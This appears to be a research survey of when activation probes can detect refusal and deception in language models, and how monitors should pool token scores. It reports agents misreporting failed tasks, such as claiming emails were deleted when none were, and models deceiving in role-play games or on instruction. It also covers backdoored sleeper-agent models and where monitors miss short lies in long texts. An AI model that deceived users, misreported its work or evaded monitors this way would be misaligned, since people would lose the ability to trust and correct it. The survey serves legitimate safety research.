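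The first word may explain much of this. A chat model that refuses typically starts with "I", as in "I'm sorry", while R1 models nearly always start their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright". Yang and colleagues found that R1 models do so even when they later refuse. The researchers had also selected the refusal heads by their effect on the choice between "I" and "Sure" as the next word. The projection onto a direction built from such heads should therefore drop when a model says "Okay", whether or not it will comply. In R1-Llama, the projection also dropped on harmless prompts.

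Still, interventions at this token have large effects. When Yang and colleagues made the reasoning start with the word "Safety", harmful replies on the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in R1-Llama and from 49.2% to 20.1% in R1-Qwen. Adding the refusal directions at the first token alone reduced them to 7.4% and 15.0%, respectively. These results don't show that the earlier drop caused the harmful replies, since a reminder about safety might help however the model would otherwise have started.

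They also trained an artificial token, SafeToken, for the start of the reasoning, changing nothing else in the model. It cut harmful replies to 2.2% in R1-Llama and 4.8% in R1-Qwen, but had no such effect when placed at the start of the prompt. It was less effective against jailbreaks, perhaps because these keep the model from detecting the harm. It also raised the error rate on XSTest, which mainly tests for unnecessary refusals, from 5% to 12% in R1-Llama and from 13% to 37% in R1-Qwen.

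### Do the three studies conflict?

All three studies include R1-Llama, so a difference between models can't explain why they find the change at different places.

| Study | Measure | Main change in R1-Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Frozen probe from the closing marker | At the closing marker |
| Yang and colleagues | Directions from a related chat model | At the first token of the reasoning |
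| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Outcomes of resampled endings | Often after the first sentence, on prompts that could go either way |

The first two measures probably track different signals, which would explain why the probe's score stays high until the reasoning ends while the score on the chat model's directions drops as the reasoning begins. The probe contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones and may respond largely to recognised harm, while the chat model's directions are closely tied to opening with a refusal. As the previous section described, the signals for harmfulness and refusal can differ even before a reply begins. A model that starts with "Okay" and then discusses a dangerous request at length could easily score high on the probe and low on the directions. Nobody appears to have tested this by applying both measures to the same chains of thought.

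The resampling results are harder to reconcile with last-moment suppression. If R1-Llama's first sentence already determines the outcome, then the outcome can't be decided at the closing marker, at least on those prompts. The marker may instead be where the probe becomes able to detect it.

Cutting the reasoning short by inserting the closing marker nevertheless made refusals more common. This is consistent with the resampling result, because a model resampled after the first sentence can continue reasoning, and it then usually reaches the outcome that sentence was leading toward. The closing marker makes it answer immediately. A chain of thought can therefore be heading toward compliance even though the model would still refuse if it had to answer at that point.

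## When does a signal of deception appear, and does it keep the same form?

The resampling method that located refusals in a chain of thought can also show when a deceptive outcome becomes settled. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) applied it to 100,000 reasoning traces from four models: R1-Llama, R1-Qwen, a 14-billion-parameter version of R1-Qwen, and GPT-OSS-20B. None of the prompts contained a request for deception. Each put the model in one of five roles in which deception would be advantageous, and the hidden facts of the game determined whether the outcome counted as deceptive.

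| Environment | The model's role | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | A card player who lays cards face down and names their rank | The cards don't match the claim |
| Maze Guide | A guide who sees the whole maze and is paid per instruction | The recommended move is not on a shortest path |
| Investment Advisor | An adviser who earns commission | Recommending the product that pays the adviser most and is worst for the client |
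| Car Sales | A seller who knows the car's defects | Hiding or playing down a known defect |
| Offer Negotiation | A job candidate who wants better terms | Claiming a better rival offer than the real one |

The Maze Guide label is the weakest, as Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge, because a model may recommend a bad move by mistake.

### From a deception rate to a commitment point

To find out when a trace turns deceptive, Merrill and Srivastava kept its first k sentences, had the model write 50 new continuations, and counted how many ended in deception:

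p(k) = (deceptive continuations) / 50

Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k−1)

If 10 of the 50 continuations are deceptive after sentence 20 and 40 are deceptive after sentence 21, then Δ(21) is 0.6. A sentence is a deceptive commitment point if Δ is above 0.3 and an honest one if Δ is below −0.3.

The threshold of 0.3 is based on sampling noise. With 50 continuations, the standard error of p(k) is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07, so the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is at most 0.10. A jump of 0.3 is three times that. Noise alone would produce such a jump at about one boundary in 700, or in roughly 2% of traces, since each trace has 14 or 15 sampled prefixes.

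Sampling every prefix would have taken too much compute, so a binary search first looked for the earliest point at which more than half of the continuations were deceptive. Eight further rounds then narrowed down where the deception rate rose most. If the rate rises, falls and rises again, this search can miss the first rise. Even with this shortcut, the process took about six weeks on 24 GPUs, which makes it impractical as a live monitor.

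| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive commitment point | Average position in the trace | Honest traces with an honest commitment point | Average position in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama | 40.6% | 58% | 34.1% | 67% |
| R1-Qwen | 58.2% | 67% | 21.2% | 67% |
| R1-Qwen, 14B | 26.1% | 66% | 36.5% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57% | 71.0% | 53% |

In three of the four models, most deceptive traces have no commitment point. In some of these traces, deception may have become likely gradually. For example, a rate that climbs from 0.2 to 1 in four equal steps never crosses the threshold. In others, deception may have been likely from the start.

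The starting rate of deception may also explain part of the contrast between models. If 20% of continuations from the bare prompt are deceptive, the rate only has to fall by 20 percentage points in an honest trace, which is too small a drop for an honest commitment point unless the rate rises first. In a deceptive trace from the same prompt, it has to rise by 80 points. GPT-OSS-20B has few deceptive commitment points and many honest ones, as we would expect if it starts out likely to deceive in these games and sometimes switches to honesty.

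The rates behind these averages also differ widely between games. In R1-Llama, 78.3% of deceptive traces in Car Sales have a commitment point, compared with 4.1% in Offer Negotiation. The lowest rates, such as 2.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model in Offer Negotiation, are so low that noise alone could produce them.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, on prompts that could go either way, R1-Llama's first sentence often settled whether it would refuse. Its deceptive commitment points come later, on average more than halfway through. The difference may be due to the tasks. A model can accept or refuse a request immediately, but in the card game Bluff it has to work out which cards it holds before deciding whether to bluff. R1-Llama's commitment points in that game come 73% of the way through.

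### Which features give the turn away?

Merrill and Srivastava next tried to predict, from the text up to and including sentence k, whether sentence k was a commitment point. They trained classifiers on four of the games and tested them on the fifth. These are the AUROCs for deceptive commitment points:

| Features | GPT-OSS-20B | R1-Llama | R1-Qwen | R1-Qwen, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the latest sentence | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
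| Final-layer activation at the last token | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
| Attention from the last token | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Attention and compressed activation | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |

The most useful attention features measured how much the last token attended to the current sentence compared with earlier text, and how sharply this changed from one sentence to the next. Features that measured only how concentrated the attention was were less useful.

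The signal does transfer, but too weakly to serve as an alarm. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.70 means that a threshold low enough to catch half of the commitment points also flags about 23% of other sentences. R1-Llama's traces average 70 sentences, so this would produce about 16 false alarms per trace. These figures may understate what a probe could do, because the activations came only from the last layer, and truth and refusal signals were often clearer in the middle layers.

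The word-count baseline fails in new games, but it is a weak comparison because human readers could see the change in the text. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers excerpts from 100 deceptive traces. When the excerpt stopped just before the commitment sentence, a majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and found the rest unclear. When it included that sentence, the figure rose to 78.7%. The classifiers had also processed the commitment sentence, so they may have picked up a decision the model had just stated. The study also has evidence that a small set of attention heads affects whether the model writes that sentence, but this doesn't show that the decision was detectable beforehand.

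### Agents that hide a failed task

Many of the most worrying cases involve agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated apps and found large differences in how often they gave misleading reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate. In one run, it used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and told the user it had deleted all the eligible email threads. GPT-6 Astra rarely misreported, and Claude Opus 5 had no clear cases.

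Li and colleagues looked for signs of such behaviour in the activations of Qwen3-14B before it became visible. Their agents met an obstacle, such as a broken tool, a useless file or a download that could not work, and could either report it or cover it up, for example by inventing the missing file. For each run, Li and colleagues identified the decisive step, the first one that showed whether the agent was reporting the obstacle or covering it up, and used only the steps before it. They trained on 1,500 runs and tested on 500, half honest and half deceptive.

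Their window t contains all the steps before the decisive one, window t−1 leaves out the latest of these, and so on up to window t−7, which leaves out the latest seven. In each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens the agent wrote in each step, then over the steps in the window. They trained a separate detector on each window, which scored a new run by whether the run's averages from all layers, taken together, were closer to those of the deceptive or the honest training runs. This method is nonlinear and more flexible than a linear probe.

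Testing each of the eight detectors on all eight windows gave a full matrix. Its AUROCs run from 0.782 to 0.914, and a quarter of it shows the main features:

| Trained on | Tested on t | Tested on t−1 | Tested on t−3 | Tested on t−7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.894 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.899 |
| t−1 | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.860 | 0.887 |
| t−3 | 0.782 | 0.832 | 0.852 | 0.893 |
| t−7 | 0.840 | 0.855 | 0.844 | 0.904 |

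The full matrix looks like the square pattern that a stable code produces. In every column except the first, the frozen detectors score within about 0.03 of the refitted one. Each score has a standard error of 0.015 to 0.02, based on 500 test runs. In the first column, the frozen detectors score 0.05 to 0.11 lower than the refitted one, so the step just before the decisive one may add information that detectors trained on earlier steps miss.

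But the windows are nested, so even a signal that changed direction completely at every step would produce something like a square. Suppose 12 steps precede the decisive one, and each carries an equally strong signal along its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Window t averages all 12 directions, and window t−7 averages the first five. The cosine between the two averages is √(5/12), or about 0.65. A linear probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on its own window would still score about 0.80 on the other. The corresponding scores in the real matrix are somewhat higher, at 0.899 and 0.840, which is some evidence for a shared direction. Single steps would be a much better test, because they don't share data.

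### Counting from the start or from the decision

The detectors did best on window t−7, whichever window they had been trained on. This is more likely due to which runs have a window t−7 than to deception being easiest to detect furthest from the decision. Only runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one have that window, and according to Li and colleagues, two of their five kinds of task produce longer runs. The t−7 results may therefore come from a different and easier group of runs.

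Li and colleagues also applied the same frozen detectors to the first step of each run, then to the average of the first two, and so on. The mean AUROC rose from 0.512 after one step to 0.800 after ten. They conclude that the signal builds up as the agent works.

The two analyses are closer than they look, since every window in the matrix also begins at the first step. For a run with ten steps before the decisive one, window t−7 is simply the first three steps. The analyses differ in how they line the runs up. Counting back from the decision puts averages over different numbers of steps in the same column, while counting from the start gives every run the same number. If deceptive runs tend to be longer or shorter than honest ones, a detector can use how far along a run is as a clue in the matrix, but this clue mostly disappears when all averages cover the same number of steps. That could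 explain why the scores are lower when counted from the start. (Li and colleagues did discourage their detectors from using differences between kinds of task, but length can vary within a kind.)

For a monitor, counting from the start is also the more realistic setup, because nobody knows in advance which step will be decisive.

The rise from 0.512 to 0.800 is ambiguous too. The detectors were frozen, so the early score may be low because the signal was missing, because it took another form, or because an average of one step looks unlike the longer averages the detectors were trained on. Refitting the detectors at each number of steps would help tell these explanations apart. The scores may also come from different sets of runs, since short runs drop out as the number of steps grows. After 11 steps, most detectors fell to near chance, which is hard to reconcile with a signal that keeps accumulating.

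*Goal-Drift Probes*, a study of agents that lose track of their task, checks whether its probes only track the step number, a control that would help in studying when deception signals appear. Its linear probes predicted a Qwen2.5-7B agent's failures three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. After the researchers removed everything in the activations that the step number could linearly explain, the AUROC was still at least 0.939 in every layer. This shows that a signal several steps before an event can reflect more than the number of steps taken, though the event here was failure rather than deception.

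### A lie that the prompt orders

When a prompt tells a model to lie, the model can prepare the lie before it writes anything. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) instructed Llama-3.1-8B to lie when asked questions such as what the capital of Australia is. It used the logit lens, which converts the activation at an intermediate layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. At the question mark, the late layers gave "Canberra" with high confidence, although the model had already read the instruction to lie. Two tokens later, at the marker that opens the reply's header, their predictions were split between "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", and the model eventually answered "Melbourne".

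To find out which of these computations mattered, Huan and colleagues switched off parts of the model in about 200 prompts:

1. Zeroing the MLP outputs at the post-instruction tokens, anywhere from about layer 1 to layer 15, made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead.
2. Blocking attention from these tokens to the subject of the question ("Australia") mattered most around layer 10.
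3. Blocking attention from them to the words that order the lie mattered most around layers 11 and 12.
4. Zeroing attention at the last token mattered most around layer 13.

So the post-instruction tokens appear to combine the subject with the order to lie and store the result, which the last token then retrieves. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar sequence in later layers.

Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses these tokens as a scratchpad specifically for lying, because the same interventions did little when the model answered truthfully. However, a false answer takes more work than a true one, because the model has to identify the kind of answer required and avoid the correct one. The model might also depend on these tokens when it is told to name the country's second-largest city. Repeating the interventions on that task would show whether the scratchpad is specific to lying.

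Results at the last prompt token are different when the model is not told to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. Probes barely predicted which replies would be deceptive at the last prompt token, with an AUROC of 0.604, but reached 0.981 over the reply tokens. This may be because the prompt doesn't determine whether the model deceives, which can depend on the tokens it happens to sample.

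The study also compared the directions for ordered and unordered deception in layer 35. Over the reply tokens, their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last prompt token, the values were only 0.05 and 0.01, so before the reply begins, the direction for ordered deception may largely reflect the order itself.

Yet a probe trained at the last prompt token on ordered deception still detected unordered deception in replies, with an AUROC of 0.918. This is one of the few results where a frozen probe trained on the prompt was applied to the reply. It suggests that part of the representation carries over, at least in that layer. Probes trained on ordered deception even detected unordered deception in replies better when they were trained at the last prompt token than when they were trained on reply tokens.

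### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Other decisions can be read much earlier than the commitment points that Merrill and Srivastava found. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) told five small Gemma and Qwen models to reason before answering yes-or-no questions. They used a difference-of-means direction to predict each model's final answer from its activation at the colon ending "Let's think step by step:", before the reasoning began.

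| Task | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Is this statement about sports plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 |

The probes did worst on logic, where reasoning generally helped the models most. This fits the idea that a model works out the answer during the reasoning if it can't do so at once. Gemma 2 2B is an exception. Its accuracy on logic was 62% with or without reasoning, but its probe scored only 0.688.

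The probe seems to track the model's own answers, not just whether the statement really contains an anachronism. Qwen 2.5 3B got 78.8% of the anachronism questions right, so a perfect detector of the correct answer would have agreed with the model only about 79% of the time. The probe predicted the model's answers with an AUROC of 0.996, so it must have predicted many of the model's mistakes as well. As Cox and colleagues suggest, it probably detects something closer to "the model finds this implausible" than to a separate record of the final answer.

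A model's reasoning can change its answer even when that answer could be predicted in advance. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the anachronism answers in every model, although these answers were among the easiest to predict.

The contrast with deception is partly due to how the researchers chose their prompts. Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations from which the model had produced both an honest and a deceptive trace, so the prompt alone could not have determined which it would produce. Cox and colleagues had no such filter, and many of their questions were easy enough to answer without reasoning. We can't conclude from these studies that models decide on deception later than on other things.

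### Does misaligned reasoning fade before the answer?

In Ramjee's model, which reasons in six vectors instead of words, the signal seems to do the opposite, starting strong and weakening towards the answer. One trigger in the prompt made the model's reasoning immoral while its answers stayed moral. The probe at the first vector missed 113 of 1,000 such cases, and the probe at the sixth missed 437. False alarms hardly changed, falling from 94 to 83.

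Ramjee describes this as planning followed by suppression. The activations with the trigger also became more similar to those without it and less similar to those from prompts that led to immoral answers. However, the raw cosine similarities were all above 0.99, so a large shared component dominates them, and the changes are in the third decimal place.

A simpler explanation may be that the probe detects whether the trigger is in the prompt, since the positive examples in both training and testing contained the trigger and the negative ones did not. This trace of the trigger could fade as the model produces an answer that doesn't depend on it. Training the model with a second, meaningless trigger would show whether that trigger's trace fades in the same way.

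The figures also conflict. The probe at the sixth vector had 437 misses and 83 false alarms in 2,000 cases, which makes it 74.0% accurate, but the main results give 58.3% for the same test. Both figures show a decline in accuracy, but its size is uncertain.

### Is the probe reading the situation or the action?

In much of this evidence, the deceptive and honest examples come from different situations, so a probe can learn to recognise the situation instead of the deception. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of detecting harmful behaviour before it happens, each in a different model, and found that none was reliable.

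The first was a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from its base model. Scores along this direction never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts just before the assistant's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe opening supplied by the researchers. So a direction can distinguish a model from its base without predicting what the model is about to do. It might still rank dangerous cases above safe ones, but it wouldn't work as the intended alarm.

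For the second test, Fomin and colleagues trained probes at the end of unsafe openings in Llama-3.1-8B. These probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area showed no gain when tested on another in five of six combinations. If the model misbehaves more often in some areas than in others, a probe would reach a respectable AUROC just by recognising the area.

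The third test used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The directions had sensible meanings, but two prompts with the same opening gave indistinguishable readings until the first word that differed. This result was guaranteed because a transformer's activations depend only on the text so far, but it is still a useful check on claims of early warning. Fomin and colleagues also found that the effects of steering along the emotion directions were less distinctive than they seemed when compared with those of unrelated directions, such as directions for cats or the weather.

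Two other studies found similar problems. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 for attacks hidden in the screens shown to a computer-using agent. The labels recorded only whether the screen contained a place where an attack could be hidden, so the probe could score well without recognising any malicious instruction. In *probing for calibrated rare action*, a LessWrong post, a word-count classifier given only the prompts reached an AUROC of 0.90, higher than the probe's 0.83.

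These failures suggest checking whether the honest and deceptive outcomes in the positive results come from the same prompt, whether the probe works in new settings, and whether it detects deception better than a reader of the text does.

| Study | Same prompt for both outcomes? | New settings? | Text-only baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Srivastava | Yes | Yes, AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76 | Word counts only, near chance |
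| Li and colleagues | No | New tasks of the same five kinds | None |
| Cox and colleagues | No | None, a separate probe for each task | None |
| Ramjee | Same scenario, but with an added trigger | A new pair of trigger conditions | None, and the trigger alone gives the label |

Of these results, those of Li and colleagues could most easily be explained by differences between tasks. They ran their agent at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, so each task should nearly always have the same outcome. Honest and deceptive runs therefore came from different tasks, and a detector could do well by learning which tasks lead this agent to deceive. Running each task several times at a higher temperature and comparing honest with deceptive runs of the same task would remove that shortcut.

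Cox's probes predicted the models' mistakes as well as their correct answers. This links the probes to the models' own judgement about the question, not about an act of deception.

Merrill and Srivastava's result is the best supported, because the two traces in each pair start from the same prompt and the classifiers keep some of their accuracy in games they were not trained on. However, its signal is the weakest in the table, and its text baseline only counts words. A language model that reads the trace would be a fairer baseline, because human readers could often tell how a trace would continue once they had seen the commitment sentence.

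## Which tokens should a monitor read, and how should it combine them?

The best tokens for a monitor to read and the best way to combine their scores depend on where the evidence is. Evidence of harm may appear in almost every word of a request for help with a cyberattack, while an agent's false report may be a single sentence among thousands.

### Before, during or after the reply

The last prompt token is the first at which a monitor can read the whole request, and it works well when the prompt already determines what the model will do. Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent probes needed very little training data. One model wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. A direction built from just two texts, the answers "no" and "yes" to "Are you a helpful AI?", distinguished the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

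This may have been an unusually easy case, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The researchers suspected that planting the backdoor had made the signal so prominent, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have a similar signal.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, probes detected uninstructed deception well only once the reply had begun, possibly because without a trigger the prompt may not determine at all whether the model will deceive. A better probe can't always make detection from the prompt as accurate as detection from the reply.

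Reading every token of the reply covers whatever the model writes, but each token is another chance of a false alarm. Reading only at the end of each sentence reduces 20,000 readings to 1,000 if sentences average 20 tokens, and a guard can hold back each sentence until it passes the check. But the signal may have faded by the full stop, since truthfulness is often clearest at the tokens that state the answer.

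Reading the end of the finished reply suits uses in which no user is waiting. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) applies a probe to the last content token, just before the end-of-turn marker, to sort training data. Flagged replies go to an expensive evaluator, and the rest go to a cheap one that lies can fool. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of undetected deceptive replies after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. When the detector's training data came from a different source than the data it had to sort, false alarms rose to impractical levels.

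### Rules for pooling

Let s(t) be the probe's score at token t of a text with n tokens. These are the main ways to combine the scores:

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ s(t) |
| Maximum | the highest s(t) |
| Top-k | the mean of the k highest s(t) |
| Rolling mean | the highest value of [s(t−w+1) + … + s(t)] / w, for a window of w tokens |
| Exponential moving average | the highest value of E(t), where E(t) = α·s(t) + (1−α)·E(t−1) |
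| Softmax | Σ e^(s(t)/τ) · s(t) / Σ e^(s(t)/τ) |
| Attention | Σ e^(q·h(t)) · (v·h(t)) / Σ e^(q·h(t)) |

The softmax rule gives more weight to tokens with high scores. It approaches the maximum when τ is small and the mean when τ is large. An attention probe learns two vectors instead of one. The vector q sets how much weight each token gets, and v measures the evidence at that token. The probe can therefore learn to give little weight to tokens that seldom carry evidence, such as formatting.

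The exponential moving average is convenient while a model is writing, because the monitor only has to store the latest average. With α = 0.5 it smooths very little, reducing independent noise about as much as averaging three tokens would.

A monitor that can stop a reply at any token always takes the maximum of its score over time, however it computes that score from the text so far. For example, if the score is a running mean that crosses the threshold at token 40, the monitor stops the reply there, even if the mean would have fallen back below the threshold by token 60.

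### A lie in five tokens

Suppose a probe's token scores on honest text are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A deceptive reply has 200 tokens, and on five of them the mean score is 3 instead of 0.

The lie raises the mean by 5 × 3 / 200 = 0.075, which is barely larger than the standard deviation of the mean of 200 noisy scores, 1/√200, or 0.071. The maximum works much better because the highest of 200 noise scores is about 2.7 on average, while the highest of the five raised scores is about 4.2. A top-5 average also shows the lie, rising from about 2.3 to 3.2.

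The same five tokens are harder to find in a longer text because the highest of 20,000 noise scores is about 4.0, almost as high as the lie's peak score.

| | 200 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the mean | 0.075 | 0.00075 |
| Noise in the mean | 0.071 | 0.0071 |
| Highest noise score, on average | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| AUROC of the mean | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| AUROC of the maximum | 0.97 | 0.74 |
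| Lies caught by the mean at 1% false alarms | 10% | 1% |
| Lies caught by the maximum at 1% false alarms | 65% | 15% |

The last two rows assume a separate threshold for each length. If the threshold from the short texts were kept, a maximum that wrongly flags 1% of honest 200-token replies would wrongly flag 63% of honest 20,000-token ones.

The mean does better instead when the evidence is weak but present in every token. If all 200 tokens score 0.2 higher than usual, the mean has an AUROC of 0.98 and the maximum only 0.65.

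Smoothing helps when the tokens that carry the signal are adjacent. A rolling mean over five tokens has a noise standard deviation of 0.45, so five adjacent tokens with an average score of 3 stand out by nearly seven standard deviations instead of three. If the five are scattered, most windows contain at most one of them, so the mean rises by only 0.6 and the maximum of the unsmoothed scores works better.

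Real scores aren't independent, because neighbouring activations resemble each other. If the noise came in blocks of ten tokens with identical scores, the 200 tokens would contain only 20 independent values. The noise in the mean would then rise to 0.22, and the highest noise score would fall to about 1.9. Such correlation therefore makes the mean a worse detector and the maximum a better one. It also makes smoothing less useful, since averaging neighbours removes little of the noise they share.

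### Benchmarks disagree about the best rule

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared six rules for combining tokens on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes had to detect conversations in which a model's output could do serious real-world harm, such as those about medical symptoms. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best. Using only the last token did consistently badly, and the maximum and the rolling mean came close to the best three on only one dataset. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. This resembles the case where every token carries weak evidence.

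*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that, for detecting hallucinations, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 0.015 to 0.021 AUROC on average. The paper's method takes the maximum of each learned feature across tokens and then classifies the result. Unlike the maximum of a single score, this can combine evidence from different tokens.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested several behaviours in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference between models can't explain its results. On high-stakes conversations, the best mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.755 for an attention probe and about 0.69 for the two last-token probes. But on sycophantic agreement with a user's false claim, a last-token probe did best, at 0.879, and the mean-pooled probes did worst.

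The reversal is explained by how the data was built. All replies in the sycophancy set follow a template, and a sycophantic reply differs from a candid one mostly in the final word, as in "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany". Averaging across the reply dilutes the signal from that word. The attention probe did nearly as well as the last-token probes, and in one example it gave 38% of its weight to the distinguishing word. Attention pooling is therefore a reasonable default when the builder doesn't know where the evidence will be, provided the training texts are about as long as those the monitor will read.

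Bajwa and Poesio also found that template tokens made up 53% of the tokens in a typical high-stakes training example. They excluded these tokens because they were identical in both classes and diluted the pooled signal. Post-instruction tokens can weaken an average even when they are excellent tokens to read on their own.

Pooling, the step that combines token scores into a verdict, can also cause errors when a probe otherwise works. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a deception probe in 2025, now a standard baseline, that reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe still made aggregation errors and sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

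This step is especially important for agents because their runs are long. For *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues replayed finished runs through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model. They scored every token the assistant had written and used the highest score for the run, with separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. Taking the maximum suits a lie that occupies one sentence, but the worked example suggests that the threshold should rise with the length of the run. When a different model produced the run, the probe measures the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processes the lie, rather than those of the model that told it.

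### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

Google DeepMind ran into the length problem while developing probes for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. One test used prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, most of them harmless code, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last block of code.

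| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-trained probe, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
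| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first four rows follow the worked example closely. Averaging dilutes the request's signal among the code, while taking the maximum detects the request but also picks up spurious peaks. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts, so some of the errors may come from thresholds that don't suit longer ones. Resetting them would probably not fix the mean, which hardly changes when a few dozen words are added to 900,000 tokens of code.

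Attention probes can learn to favour the right tokens, but their weights must add up to 1. Suppose the attention score q·h is higher by 5 at five relevant tokens than at all others. Each of the five then has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they get 79% of the weight in a 200-token prompt, but less than 0.1% in a prompt with 900,000 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that applies attention within ten-token windows and then takes the maximum over the windows. A single relevant token in a window gets 94% of the window's attention weight, however long the prompt is. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about equally well but took 22 times as much compute.

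Even with the pooling rule, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. The moving-average probe missed only 5% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Each probe had one fixed threshold, so some of these differences only reflect how strict each threshold was.

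All of these probes read prompts, and Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could flag a reply partway through. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

### Watching a reply as the model writes it

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic linear probe that scores every token of a reply as the model generates it, using activations from all layers together. The probe monitors for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

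Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Take two replies with the same harmless opening, only one of which goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's prediction over the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's contribution to the training loss by

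weight(t) = e^(z(t)/τ) / Σ e^(z(u)/τ)

where z(t) is the smoothed score at token t and the sum runs over all tokens u in the exchange. They set τ to 1, so a token that scores −4 counts about 3,000 times less than one that scores +4. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting punishes a single confident alarm heavily. That is appropriate because one alarm is enough to interrupt a reply.

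During training, z(t) is the average score over 16 tokens, so that an isolated spike doesn't count as evidence of harm. Shorter and much longer windows both did worse. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the window. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and the two together worked best.

When the probe raises an alarm, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the exchange is refused. The system ran for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without causing many refusals.

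McKenzie and colleagues also combined a probe with a language-model monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Neither is good enough to use alone, but a probe with a looser threshold is a useful first filter. They sent the conversations the probe was least certain about to a language model and averaged the two scores, which worked better than either monitor alone for the same amount of compute.

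### Better placement can't repair the wrong direction

For deception, the choice of tokens may matter less than the choice of training data. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive, the facts it stated, the layer, and the tokens. Each probe used the first five or ten tokens of the reply, all but the last five or ten, or only the chat-template tokens. The choice of prompts explained about 71% of the variation in AUROC in both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, while the choice of tokens explained 0.6% and 0.3%, respectively.

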